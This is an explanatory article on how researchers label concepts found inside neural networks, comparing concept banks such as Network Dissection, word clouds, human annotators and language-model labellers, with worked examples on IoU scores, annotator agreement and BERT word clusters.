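# How concepts found inside AI models get their labels: word clouds, human annotators, concept banks and language models

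## What it means to label a concept found inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. A network such as a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, puts those lists through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a prediction, usually of the next word. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the numbers, so nobody knows in advance what any one of them stands for. Researchers have nonetheless found ways to pull out pieces of the calculation that seem to track something recognisable, such as Arabic script or a bug in a program. Each piece arrives as a column of numbers. A person or a program then has to write a few words beside it, and those words are its label. (Papers also call a label an explanation, an interpretation or a description.)

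### Neurons, directions, features and clusters

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A neuron is one position in this list, and its activation is the number there for a given token. Researchers usually say a neuron fires when its activation is above zero.

One can also take a weighted sum of neurons, such as 0.6 times one minus 0.8 times another. If we treat the whole list of neuron values as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, the weighted sum measures how far the point lies along some direction. For a single neuron, that direction runs along an axis. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for anything inside a network that gives one number for each input, including all of these.

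Take an invented unit and five short texts. The activation shown is the highest that the unit reaches on any token of the text.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| The dog slept by the door. | 9.0 |
| Two dogs barked all night. | 8.7 |
| The cat hid under the bed. | 6.1 |
| A wolf crossed the frozen river. | 0.0 |
| The bank raised its rates. | 0.0 |

A unit's top examples are the inputs in a dataset that activate it most, which here are the two sentences about dogs. Real datasets are far larger, and labellers see a handful of the top texts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024), Anthropic's study of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, takes its illustrations from the top 20.

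Real neurons are often much harder to label than this one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and no short label fits it. The usual explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

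A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network, and its task is to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations for one token, b is a constant list, each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that direction in x. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the sum of the f's, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. A feature is one of these learned directions together with its activation f. Bricken and colleagues learned sets of 512 to 131,072 features from a layer of 512 neurons. One feature fires on Arabic script, but when they searched the top 20 examples of the layer's neurons for Arabic, they found only one text.

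Some projects start from words instead. A language model computes a separate list of numbers for each occurrence of a word, so "bank" beside a river and "bank" beside a loan get different lists. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) ran a clustering algorithm on these lists from BERT, an early language model from Google, and got 1,000 groups of word occurrences with similar lists. Each cluster needs a label just as a unit does, although a cluster has members and no graded activation.

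### Why the names are missing

These procedures make no reference to meaning. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately using few active features, and the clustering algorithm minimises distances. The researcher gets back an index number. The best-known feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is 34M/31164353, which researchers named "Golden Gate Bridge" after looking at the texts that activate it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions as separate steps. Labelling belongs to the second step, and a label is a hypothesis until someone tests it. The paper adds that researchers have commonly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions.

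Probing works in the opposite order. The researcher first chooses a property, then collects examples with and without it and trains a classifier to predict the property from the model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method for language models. If the classifier is a simple weighted sum, its weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the property the researcher chose serves as that direction's label.

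A probe can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that had learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect and would probably not have listed beforehand. Dalvi and colleagues make a similar criticism of studies of language models, and their clusters partly support it. They counted a cluster as matching an established linguistic category if at least 90% of its tokens belonged to that category. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, more than any other scheme they tried. Some of the rest may be junk, but others draw finer distinctions than the schemes do, such as between baseball players and soccer players.

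### Three claims in one label

Whoever writes "dogs" beside the invented unit may mean up to three things:

1. The unit fires on texts about dogs.
2. It fires on nothing else.
3. When it fires, it pushes the model's output towards dogs.

Bricken and colleagues test these separately. They call the first property sensitivity and the second specificity, and the third concerns downstream effects.

On the five texts, "dogs" passes the first test because both sentences about dogs activate the unit, but it fails the second because the sentence about a cat does too. "Animals" passes the second test, since the unit activates only for animals, but fails the first because the unit stays at zero for the wolf. "Pets" passes both tests, though it would fail the first if the unit stayed at zero for a sixth sentence about a goldfish.

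Oikarinen and colleagues work through nearly the same case with six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the first three. Of the pictures on which the neuron fires, two thirds show a dog and all show an animal. Of the pictures that show an animal, only half make it fire. Perhaps the commonest way of checking a label is to show people the top examples and ask whether the label describes them, and this measures only the first kind of share. "Animal" gets full marks. A fairer score divides the pictures that both show the concept and make the neuron fire by the pictures that do either. "Pet" then gets 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. (Readers of this literature should watch the vocabulary. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the activation, so their "precision" is sensitivity and their "recall" is specificity. Anyone who thinks of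 the unit as a detector of the concept will expect the two names the other way round.)

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) use the strict reading, under which a label holds only if the unit fires on every string the label describes and on no others. One neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL, labeled "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Even the strict reading requires some interpretation. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", the researchers had to decide whether to include 2000 and 2003.

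Hardly any label passes a test that strict, so in practice the first two claims are matters of degree. The Arabic feature is a good example because a program can recognise Arabic script from its characters. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Among those active tokens, the share that is Arabic rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired there instead. "Arabic script" still seems a good label, though it describes the strong activations best.

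How much the weak activations matter is in dispute. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the researchers had a language model rate about 1,000 activating texts from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations matched the label well. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that by the same measure, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had already argued that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That is a reason to care most about the strongest activations, but it doesn't show that the label fits the weaker ones.

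Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires texts about the concept that nobody chose by looking at the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 snippets on which a feature fires and asked for ten similar ones. If the snippets are about watermelons, a new one might be a recipe for watermelon sorbet. They then counted how many of the new texts the feature fired on. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which texts were generated, found 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples, so poor generated texts probably don't explain the failures. The 6% failure rate is modest, but the true rate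 may be higher because the researchers had first excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when they shortened the text.

The third claim needs a different kind of experiment. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports one feature that fires on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, and on similar slips in the languages C and Scheme. It does not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, but it does fire on a division by zero. The researchers labelled the feature "errors in code" based on short tests like these. Then they changed the feature's value while the model was running, a technique called steering. When they set it to three times its normal maximum, the model responded to correct code with an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model responded to faulty code with the output that the code would have produced without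 the bug. These effects are consistent with the label, but the experiment does not show how much the feature contributes in normal operation, because both values lie well outside the ordinary range.

A feature can also respond to one concept and promote another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war when amplified. Together, these suggest trade wars and bidding wars. A label based only on the activating texts would describe the inputs accurately but miss the connection to war. Likewise, the table of five texts for the invented unit provides no evidence for or against the third claim.

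### What the labeller sees, and who the labeller is

Four ways of labelling recur in the literature:

- With a concept bank, a program compares a unit's activations with a fixed stock of annotated examples and takes the name of the best match, as in Network Dissection, a 2017 method for image models.
- A word cloud prints the words of a cluster together, the most frequent ones largest.
- In human annotation, people look at the evidence and write down what it has in common.
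- A language model can read the top examples and write the label itself, as GPT-4 did for the neurons of GPT-2 XL in the 2023 OpenAI work that Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise.

The list of word clouds, human annotators, concept banks and language models combines two separate choices: what evidence to display, and who or what turns it into words. A word cloud only displays evidence, so a person or a language model still has to look at it and supply a label such as "German towns". Top examples are also a display, and Sharkey and colleagues note that either humans or AI systems may interpret them. Some methods combine human and automated work. *MILAN*, the procedure in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), learned from people's descriptions of image regions and then wrote labels for neurons on its own. With a concept bank, people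 annotate the examples first, and the labelling itself is a lookup.

The distinction matters when a label is wrong, because a better labeller cannot make up for a poor display. Even a careful reader who sees only the top two texts for the invented unit will write "dogs". Dalvi and colleagues found two clusters of decimal numbers that look much the same when shown as word clouds, although one contains percentages and the other sums of money. The difference is clear from the sentences the numbers came from, which their annotators could also see.

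A labelling project can use a fixed or open vocabulary. A concept bank can only return words it contains, whereas an open vocabulary allows any text, including vague text. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that language models often write overly broad labels and that the wording changes with the prompt. A label can also combine several concepts. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) mentions a method for image models whose labels are sums, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat".

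Another question is what evidence the labeller saw, and a third is how much time and money each label takes. Dalvi and colleagues had people annotate only clusters from BERT's final layer, because annotation is expensive. The largest autoencoder in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 34 million features. Many never fire, but labelling all of them at one minute each would take one person about 65 years of nonstop work.

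A label may be wrong if annotators disagree with one another, a second model fails to predict the activations from the label, or steering produces something unexpected. Sparse autoencoders complicate this, because a feature is itself only a learned approximation to something in the model. If a "watermelon" feature does not fire on the sorbet recipe, the label may be too broad, or the label may be fine and the feature may fire on only some of the texts it should. A test that starts from the label cannot distinguish between these explanations, so Tian and colleagues generated their texts from the feature's examples, without using the label.

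## Network Dissection: matching units to a bank of annotated concepts

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues applied the concept-bank approach to image networks. They gathered images on which people had already marked concepts such as dogs, wheels and wood, ran them through a network, and checked which marked regions each unit's activations overlapped.

### From annotated pixels to a label

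The concept bank is an image set called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". Bau and colleagues built it by merging five existing sets covering scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials and textures. Annotators had outlined the exact pixels for most concepts, but scenes such as "kitchen" and textures such as "chequered" are labelled for the whole image. A program then gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

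To merge the sets, the researchers combined synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 overly general terms, such as "machine" for a car. A pixel originally labelled "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", as "leg" and, if the cat is black, as "black". They kept only concepts with at least ten example images, which left 1,197. Coverage is very uneven, with about 59,000 examples for the average colour and 38 for the average scene.

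The units belong to convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. A convolutional unit applies one small filter at every position in the image, so it returns a grid of activations. In the last layers of VGG-16, one of the networks they labelled, the grid is 14 by 14. The procedure for a unit k is:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
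2. Find the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, so that P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image's annotations and mark the pixels where it reaches T_k. The marked pixels are the unit's mask, M_k.
4. For every concept c, compare the unit's mask with the pixels annotated as c, written L_c. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images:

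   IoU = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

5. Take the concept with the highest score. If the score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept and gets its name as a label.

The sums exclude images that have no annotations in the concept's category. Otherwise, a unit that detects wood would get a lower score for activating on wooden tables in images where nobody had labeled the materials.

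Suppose that, over the whole data set, a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, annotators marked 4,000 pixels as "horse", and 400 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,600 pixels, so the score is 400/4,600 = 0.087. That is over twice the cut-off, so the unit's label is "horse" unless another concept scores higher. Yet only 40% of the unit's mask lies on horses (its specificity), and the mask covers 10% of the horse pixels (its sensitivity). The score combines these two measures, like the score for the neuron that fired on two dogs and a cat, but it counts pixels instead of pictures.

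### Which units got labels, and whether people agreed

Several units in a layer often share a label, so Network Dissection compared networks by the number of distinct concepts their units matched. ResNet matched the most, and AlexNet, the shallowest network, matched the fewest. Networks trained to classify scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of single objects. A scene usually contains several objects, so detecting them may help a network classify it.

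*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a later version of the method to VGG-16. This version used the top 1% of activations and 1,825 concepts, and it replaced the human annotations with the output of a segmentation network, which outlines objects automatically. Among the 512 units of the last convolutional layer, it found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first layers.

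The labels also depend on the task a network is trained to do. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the labels by human raters. For each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, three people had looked at the top image patches and written a short phrase. Other raters then checked the phrases, and a unit counted as interpretable if they confirmed its phrase. For the interpretable units only, a further group saw 15 top images with the active regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. This group saw phrases from people and from Network Dissection in random order, without knowing which were which.

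| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human labels accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The program did worse than people in every layer, much worse in the first and less so in the last. In the last layer, raters accepted 75% of its labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, compared with 96% of the human labels for texture units. These figures don't cover the 62 units in that layer that people could not describe either.

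The comparison somewhat favours the human labels, because people wrote them and raters judged them by looking at top images, whereas Network Dissection scores a label over the whole data set. The two approaches can give different results. For example, Zhou and colleagues show a mixture of units whose top images consistently contain heads, but which scores lower over all the images than a single unit for heads.

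That mixture comes from an experiment on whether it makes sense to label single units. Earlier work had reported that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random weighted sums of them. This is a rotation of the space of activations, so it loses no information, and the next layer can undo it. The number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80%, and by less when the rotation was smaller. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers on rotated activations, the network classified 51.7% of scenes correctly, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

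Single units in this network therefore match nameable concepts far better than random directions do, even though the network could work about as well if they didn't. But random directions are a weak baseline, and the experiment does not show whether some other set of directions, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, would be even easier to label.

### What the bank costs and what it leaves out

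Almost all the work in this method is done before any unit is labelled. Outlining objects pixel by pixel is slow, but other groups had already done it for the five source datasets, and nobody has to repeat it for a new network. Labelling a unit then only requires running the images through the network and counting pixels, with no training or human judgement.

This makes it practical to label the same units repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues did so throughout the training of an AlexNet and found that one unit detected roads before it came to detect aeroplanes. They also took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept, while one unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

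The method's main limit is its vocabulary. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching an understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit for the corner of a room. A unit for the legs of wooden stools may also score below the cut-off for "chair", because it covers so little of each chair. The method also misses concepts that several units represent jointly, because it scores units one at a time. Matching word clusters to established linguistic categories, as Dalvi and colleagues did for BERT, is likewise limited by the categories available.

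An unlabelled unit may therefore be meaningless, or it may represent a concept that nobody annotated. A missing concept can also lead the program to choose a related but inexact label. For one AlexNet unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" but the program chose "crosswalk". The choice of concepts also affects comparisons between networks. Broden takes many of its objects from a collection of scenes, which may be partly why scene networks do better in these comparisons.

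A unit's label also depends on the activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe one unit that is sensitive to horses and another that is sensitive to paintings. The scores reflect this difference at the usual threshold of 0.5%, but with a looser threshold, which includes weaker activations, the best match for both units is the colour brown. Neither result is exactly wrong because, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a label that fits the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones.

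### Is a 4% overlap enough?

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben, in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), thinks the evidence is much weaker than it looks. He sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the unit must change how the concept figures in the network's predictions. On the first condition, he objects that the cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low and is not justified, and that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.3. He also notes that as many as 37 units in ResNet match "airplane", which does not suggest one unit per concept.

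A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels. If the mask fell at random, its expected score would be at most 0.005 for a concept of any size, so the cut-off of 0.04 is at least eight times what chance would give. Low scores are partly a result of the method, because a small mask cannot fill a large region. A concept that covers 5% of the pixels can score at most 0.1, and one that covers more than 12.5% cannot reach 0.04. These figures are approximate because the sums skip some images.

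High scores are also hard to get for networks designed to outline objects. The segmentation network that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 had an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects, so 9% is respectable for a unit that wasn't trained to detect any particular concept. One VGG-16 unit scored 9% for "airplane". Its peak activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the dataset's other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The network had learned from scenes such as runways and hangars, without labels for aeroplanes.

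Still, Freiesleben is right that a score of 0.04 alone is weak evidence for a label. If the concept's region is the same size as the unit's mask, that score means they share about 8% of their pixels, and the other 92% of the unit's strongest responses lie outside the concept's region. Random mixtures of units also pass the cut-off sometimes, since a fifth of the concepts remained after the full rotation. A score just above the cut-off shows that the unit and the concept are associated, but not that the label describes most of what the unit responds to.

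Testing the condition about removal requires intervening in the network. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off single units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Removing a unit that fires on beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

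Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes, with 200 test images each, will exaggerate such drops. But Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on random directions and found smaller drops. They also tried to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most, using only the unit's scores for all the concepts in Broden. They were right for 38.7% of units in networks not used to train the predictor, far better than guessing among 365 classes, so the scores carry some information about a unit's function.

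Freiesleben is unconvinced and puts the average loss on a class at around 8%. He guesses that removing all 37 "airplane" units would only slightly reduce ResNet's ability to detect aeroplanes. The 2020 experiments by Bau and colleagues make that guess less plausible, although they tested VGG-16, not ResNet. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all scene classes hardly changed. With only those 20 units kept and the other 492 removed, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

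This is good evidence that small groups of units matter for particular scenes, but it isn't quite the test Freiesleben asks for. The researchers chose units by how much removing them hurt classification of a scene, and then looked at the units' labels. A direct test would choose units by label and measure the effect of removing them on the labelled concept.

Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units with the highest scores for "tree" in a network that generates pictures of churches, then measured the trees in 10,000 generated pictures. The area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%. Other objects stayed in place, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to the sky. The labels predicted the effect of the intervention, at least for groups of 20 high-scoring units. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units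 must also help produce trees. The result also doesn't show that the label is reliable for a single unit with a score of 0.05.

### Loosening the vocabulary

Later methods try to go beyond Broden's fixed list of concepts, but each has a drawback. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these methods. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas made the smallest change in 2020, when they kept the IoU score but let a label combine concepts with logical operators. For example, Network Dissection found a unit that fires on both horses and dogs, which a label such as "horse OR dog" could describe but a single word cannot. These labels are longer, and finding them takes a much larger search. Because adding candidates cannot lower the best score, some of the improvement may come from luck. The method also still needs images with the concepts outlined.

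CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2023, doesn't need the outlines. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists of numbers. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any word fits any image. CLIP-Dissect does this for a long list of words and labels each unit with the word whose best-fitting images are also the ones that activate the unit. The concept bank is just this word list, typically the 20,000 most common English words, and anyone can add to it. However, the label no longer depends on where in the image the unit is active, and it is only as accurate as CLIP's estimates.

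MILAN learned from people's descriptions and doesn't use a list of concepts, so it can write any phrase, including a useless one. Kopf and colleagues found labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing". To compare methods, they had an image generator draw pictures from each label and measured how often a drawn picture activated the unit more than an ordinary photograph did, with 0.5 expected by chance. Across six networks, MILAN's average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 and CLIP-Dissect's from 0.78 to 0.95. MILAN may have scored lower partly because labels like "similar patterns" are hard for the generator to draw, but such labels are also of little use to a reader.

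In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues labelled the features of a sparse autoencoder, trained on the output of CLIP's image network, instead of neurons. Each feature has a direction in the same space in which CLIP places words, so they compared that direction with 20,000 English words and took the nearest as the label. The method needs no annotations, and needs images only to train the autoencoder, but it works only for a model whose activations share a space with text. People judged the features more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, and the labels generally more accurate than those CLIP-Dissect gave to the neurons. Features whose nearest word was far away were often hard to interpret, so a large distance is some indication that the label is bad.

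The vocabulary problem remains in a milder form. Two features both got the label "tree", although one fired on Christmas trees and the other on trees in fields. When Rao and colleagues added "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the list, each feature got the right label. When they removed "bridges", two features for bridges were labeled "prague" and "lisbon". A method that must choose from a list gives a label even when the right word is missing, and a reader can't tell this from the label alone.

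A much bigger vocabulary only partly solves the problem. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) used about two million classes from Wikipedia's category hierarchy to label the 64 neurons of a late layer in a scene classifier. For each neuron, they collected images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and images that reached at most 20%. A logic program then searched the hierarchy for a class, or a combination of classes, that covered the first group and excluded the second. Unlike CLIP's reasoning, every step of the program's reasoning can be inspected. However, its only information about what an image contains comes from human annotations of the image's objects, so it can use broader terms for those objects but can't identify an object that nobody annotated.

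The researchers tested each label by searching Google Images for it and counting how many of the results activated the neuron. They called a label confirmed if at least 80% did. By this standard, their method got 20 labels confirmed and CLIP-Dissect 8. GPT-4, which had read only the lists of annotated objects for the two groups of images, got 27. Neuron 1 shows how far apart the labels can be:

| Method | Label for neuron 1 | Images of the label that activate it | Other images that activate it |
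|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia hierarchy | cross_walk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | restaurants | 32.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4 | Street Scene | 92.1% | 29.9% |

"Restaurants" is clearly wrong, and CLIP-Dissect gave it to six other neurons. The other two labels both fit, and "cross_walk" is the more specific. But confirmation depends only on the third column, which measures sensitivity and not specificity. "Central_reservation" was confirmed for neuron 43 because 95.5% of the images with that label activated the neuron, even though 85.0% of the other images did too.

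The Wikipedia method's score did not predict which labels would pass a test on new images. For neuron 60, it chose "paper_towels, jar", which separated the original images almost perfectly (0.999 out of 1), but none of 87 new images of paper towels and jars activated the neuron. With so many classes to choose from, the program can nearly always find one that happens to separate two groups of images, so testing on new images matters more for a label from a huge vocabulary than for one from Broden.

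Language models that accept images can now write labels without a concept bank. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 images that activate a feature and images that do not, asked it to describe the feature, and then had it use the description to sort new images. For satellite photographs, descriptions based on a random sample from the upper half of the activations scored 71.2%, while those based on the most strongly activating images scored 65.0%. Chance is 50%. The most strongly activating images can be unrepresentative. For example, a feature for weakly stained tissue may activate most strongly on an empty microscope slide. A few such slides would barely affect a Network Dissection score, which counts pixels over the whole data set, but they could be the only activating images a language model is given.

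## BERT's word clusters, labelled by people and then by ChatGPT

Network Dissection relies on images that people annotated beforehand. Language researchers have similar resources, such as dictionaries and texts in which every word is tagged with its part of speech. They can also ask a person or a language model to name a group of words. Researchers have used all three methods on one set of clusters from BERT, so we can compare the labellers on the same material. Dalvi and colleagues made the clusters, compared them with existing tags and had people label a sample, which became a dataset called BERT ConceptNet. The following year, a team that included two of the same researchers gave the sample to ChatGPT to label.

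### How 210,000 words became 1,000 clusters

The text was 250,000 sentences of news, about 5 million words. That was far too many to cluster, so Dalvi and colleagues dropped function words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. About 210,000 word occurrences remained. For each one, they recorded the list of 768 numbers that BERT computes at a given layer. (Where BERT splits a word into pieces, they averaged the lists for the pieces.)

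The clustering algorithm starts with every occurrence as a cluster of its own and then merges two clusters at a time. It always picks the merger that adds least to the total spread, meaning the sum of squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters. If clusters A and B have n_A and n_B members and centres m_A and m_B, merging them adds

n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²

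So nearby clusters merge first, and at equal distance small clusters merge before large ones. The mergers form a tree, in which two clusters are siblings if they merge with each other.

Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters by judgement, because two standard methods for choosing the number gave no reliable answer. They wanted to avoid both clusters of more than 1,000 tokens and many clusters with fewer than five different words. The number of clusters affects the labels. American and British rock bands were in separate clusters, but with fewer clusters they might have been in one, correctly labelled "rock bands".

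The method also needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 points, because it stores the distance between every pair. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, replaced it with k-means, which compares each point only with the cluster centres. On the same 245,000 words, from a BERT trained further to tag parts of speech, 60% of the k-means clusters matched a single part of speech, compared with 48% for the older method. Because k-means needs less memory, they could also cluster words from Llama 2, a much larger model.

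### What the annotators saw

The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with the sentences that its words came from. They answered two questions, with "don't know or can't judge" as an option for both:

1. Is the cluster meaningful?
2. Can this cluster and its sibling be combined to form a meaningful group?

A cluster was meaningful if its words had something in common in meaning, grammar or spelling. Annotators who judged a cluster meaningful had to label it with a path from broad to narrow, such as "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey". A cluster could have several labels. For example, one cluster of words ending in "-year-old" got labels for its hyphens, its suffix, its part of speech (adjective) and its subject (age). Annotators had no labels to choose from at the start, but each new label joined a list they saw in later rounds, and this list gradually became something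 like a concept bank.

People labelled only a random sample of 279 clusters, all from BERT's last layer. Three annotators looked at each cluster and then settled their disagreements. They judged 243 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. They also considered 187 pairs of sibling clusters and found that 142 (75.9%) made sense as a combined group. They produced 174 different labels, though an appendix to the paper gives the number as 183. Most of the 174 labels (152) concern meaning, perhaps partly because the annotators were told to give meaning priority over grammar.

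Some clusters would have been hard to anticipate. One contains words such as "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues point out that the sentences these words come from often don't indicate anyone's sex. One is a headline about the "good housekeeping" of welfare staff, but BERT still placed the word among the female roles.

To label more words, Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to assign new words to the labelled clusters. It was right 75% of the time on held-out data, so they kept only assignments it made with at least 97% confidence. The resulting dataset has 997,195 labelled words, but people labelled only the original clusters.

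### What a word cloud hides

The annotators needed sentences to distinguish clusters such as the two sets of decimals described earlier, one of percentages and one of sums of money. These two clusters share a parent in the cluster tree, which suggests that BERT groups decimals together and then separates them by use.

A word cloud combines all occurrences with the same spelling, so it loses the contextual information in BERT's lists. It also doesn't show which other clusters contain the same word, so someone who sees "9.6" in one cloud can't tell that other instances of "9.6" are in the neighboring cluster.

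The size of the words can also mislead. A large word occurs often, but it isn't necessarily typical of the cluster or important to the model. A word near the edge of the cluster can be printed larger than one at its centre. Size is especially uninformative here because no word could occur more than ten times in the clustered data. The largest word in a cloud may be one that fell just below the cut-off, while more common words with the same meaning are missing.

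Even with the sentences, the labels describe only what the words have in common. Dalvi and colleagues did not alter BERT's activations to see whether its predictions changed, so we can't tell from a label such as "ice hockey" what the model does with the cluster.

### How far the annotators agreed

Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

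κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of answer pairs that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree if everyone answered at random but gave each answer as often as they really did. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance matters a lot when most answers are the same. Suppose two people each say yes to a random 87.1% of clusters and no to the rest. They will agree on about 0.871² + 0.129² = 77.5% of the clusters. Raw agreement on the first question was 91.7%, but kappa counts only the agreement above chance. With these rounded numbers, kappa is (0.917 − 0.775) / (1 − 0.775) = 0.63, close to the reported 0.61. For the second question, raw agreement was lower, at 82.1%, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.64, because the answers were more evenly divided. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count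 as "substantial" agreement.

These values probably overstate how well the annotators agreed with one another. Each is an average of three comparisons between an annotator's answers and the final answers, which that annotator had helped to settle. The values also cover only the yes-or-no questions. Two people who agree that a cluster is meaningful may still label it differently, and Dalvi and colleagues did not measure how often they did.

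### Matching the clusters to existing tags

The annotators' labels can be compared with those from a concept bank, which here consisted of several existing tag sets covering parts of speech, types of meaning, sentence structure, capital letters and more. Under the rule described earlier, that 90% of a cluster's tokens must carry a tag, parts of speech matched the most clusters (30%), followed by capitalisation (23%). Every other tag set matched 10% or fewer. The shares overlap because a cluster can match more than one tag set. For example, a cluster of surnames can match both "proper noun" and "title case".

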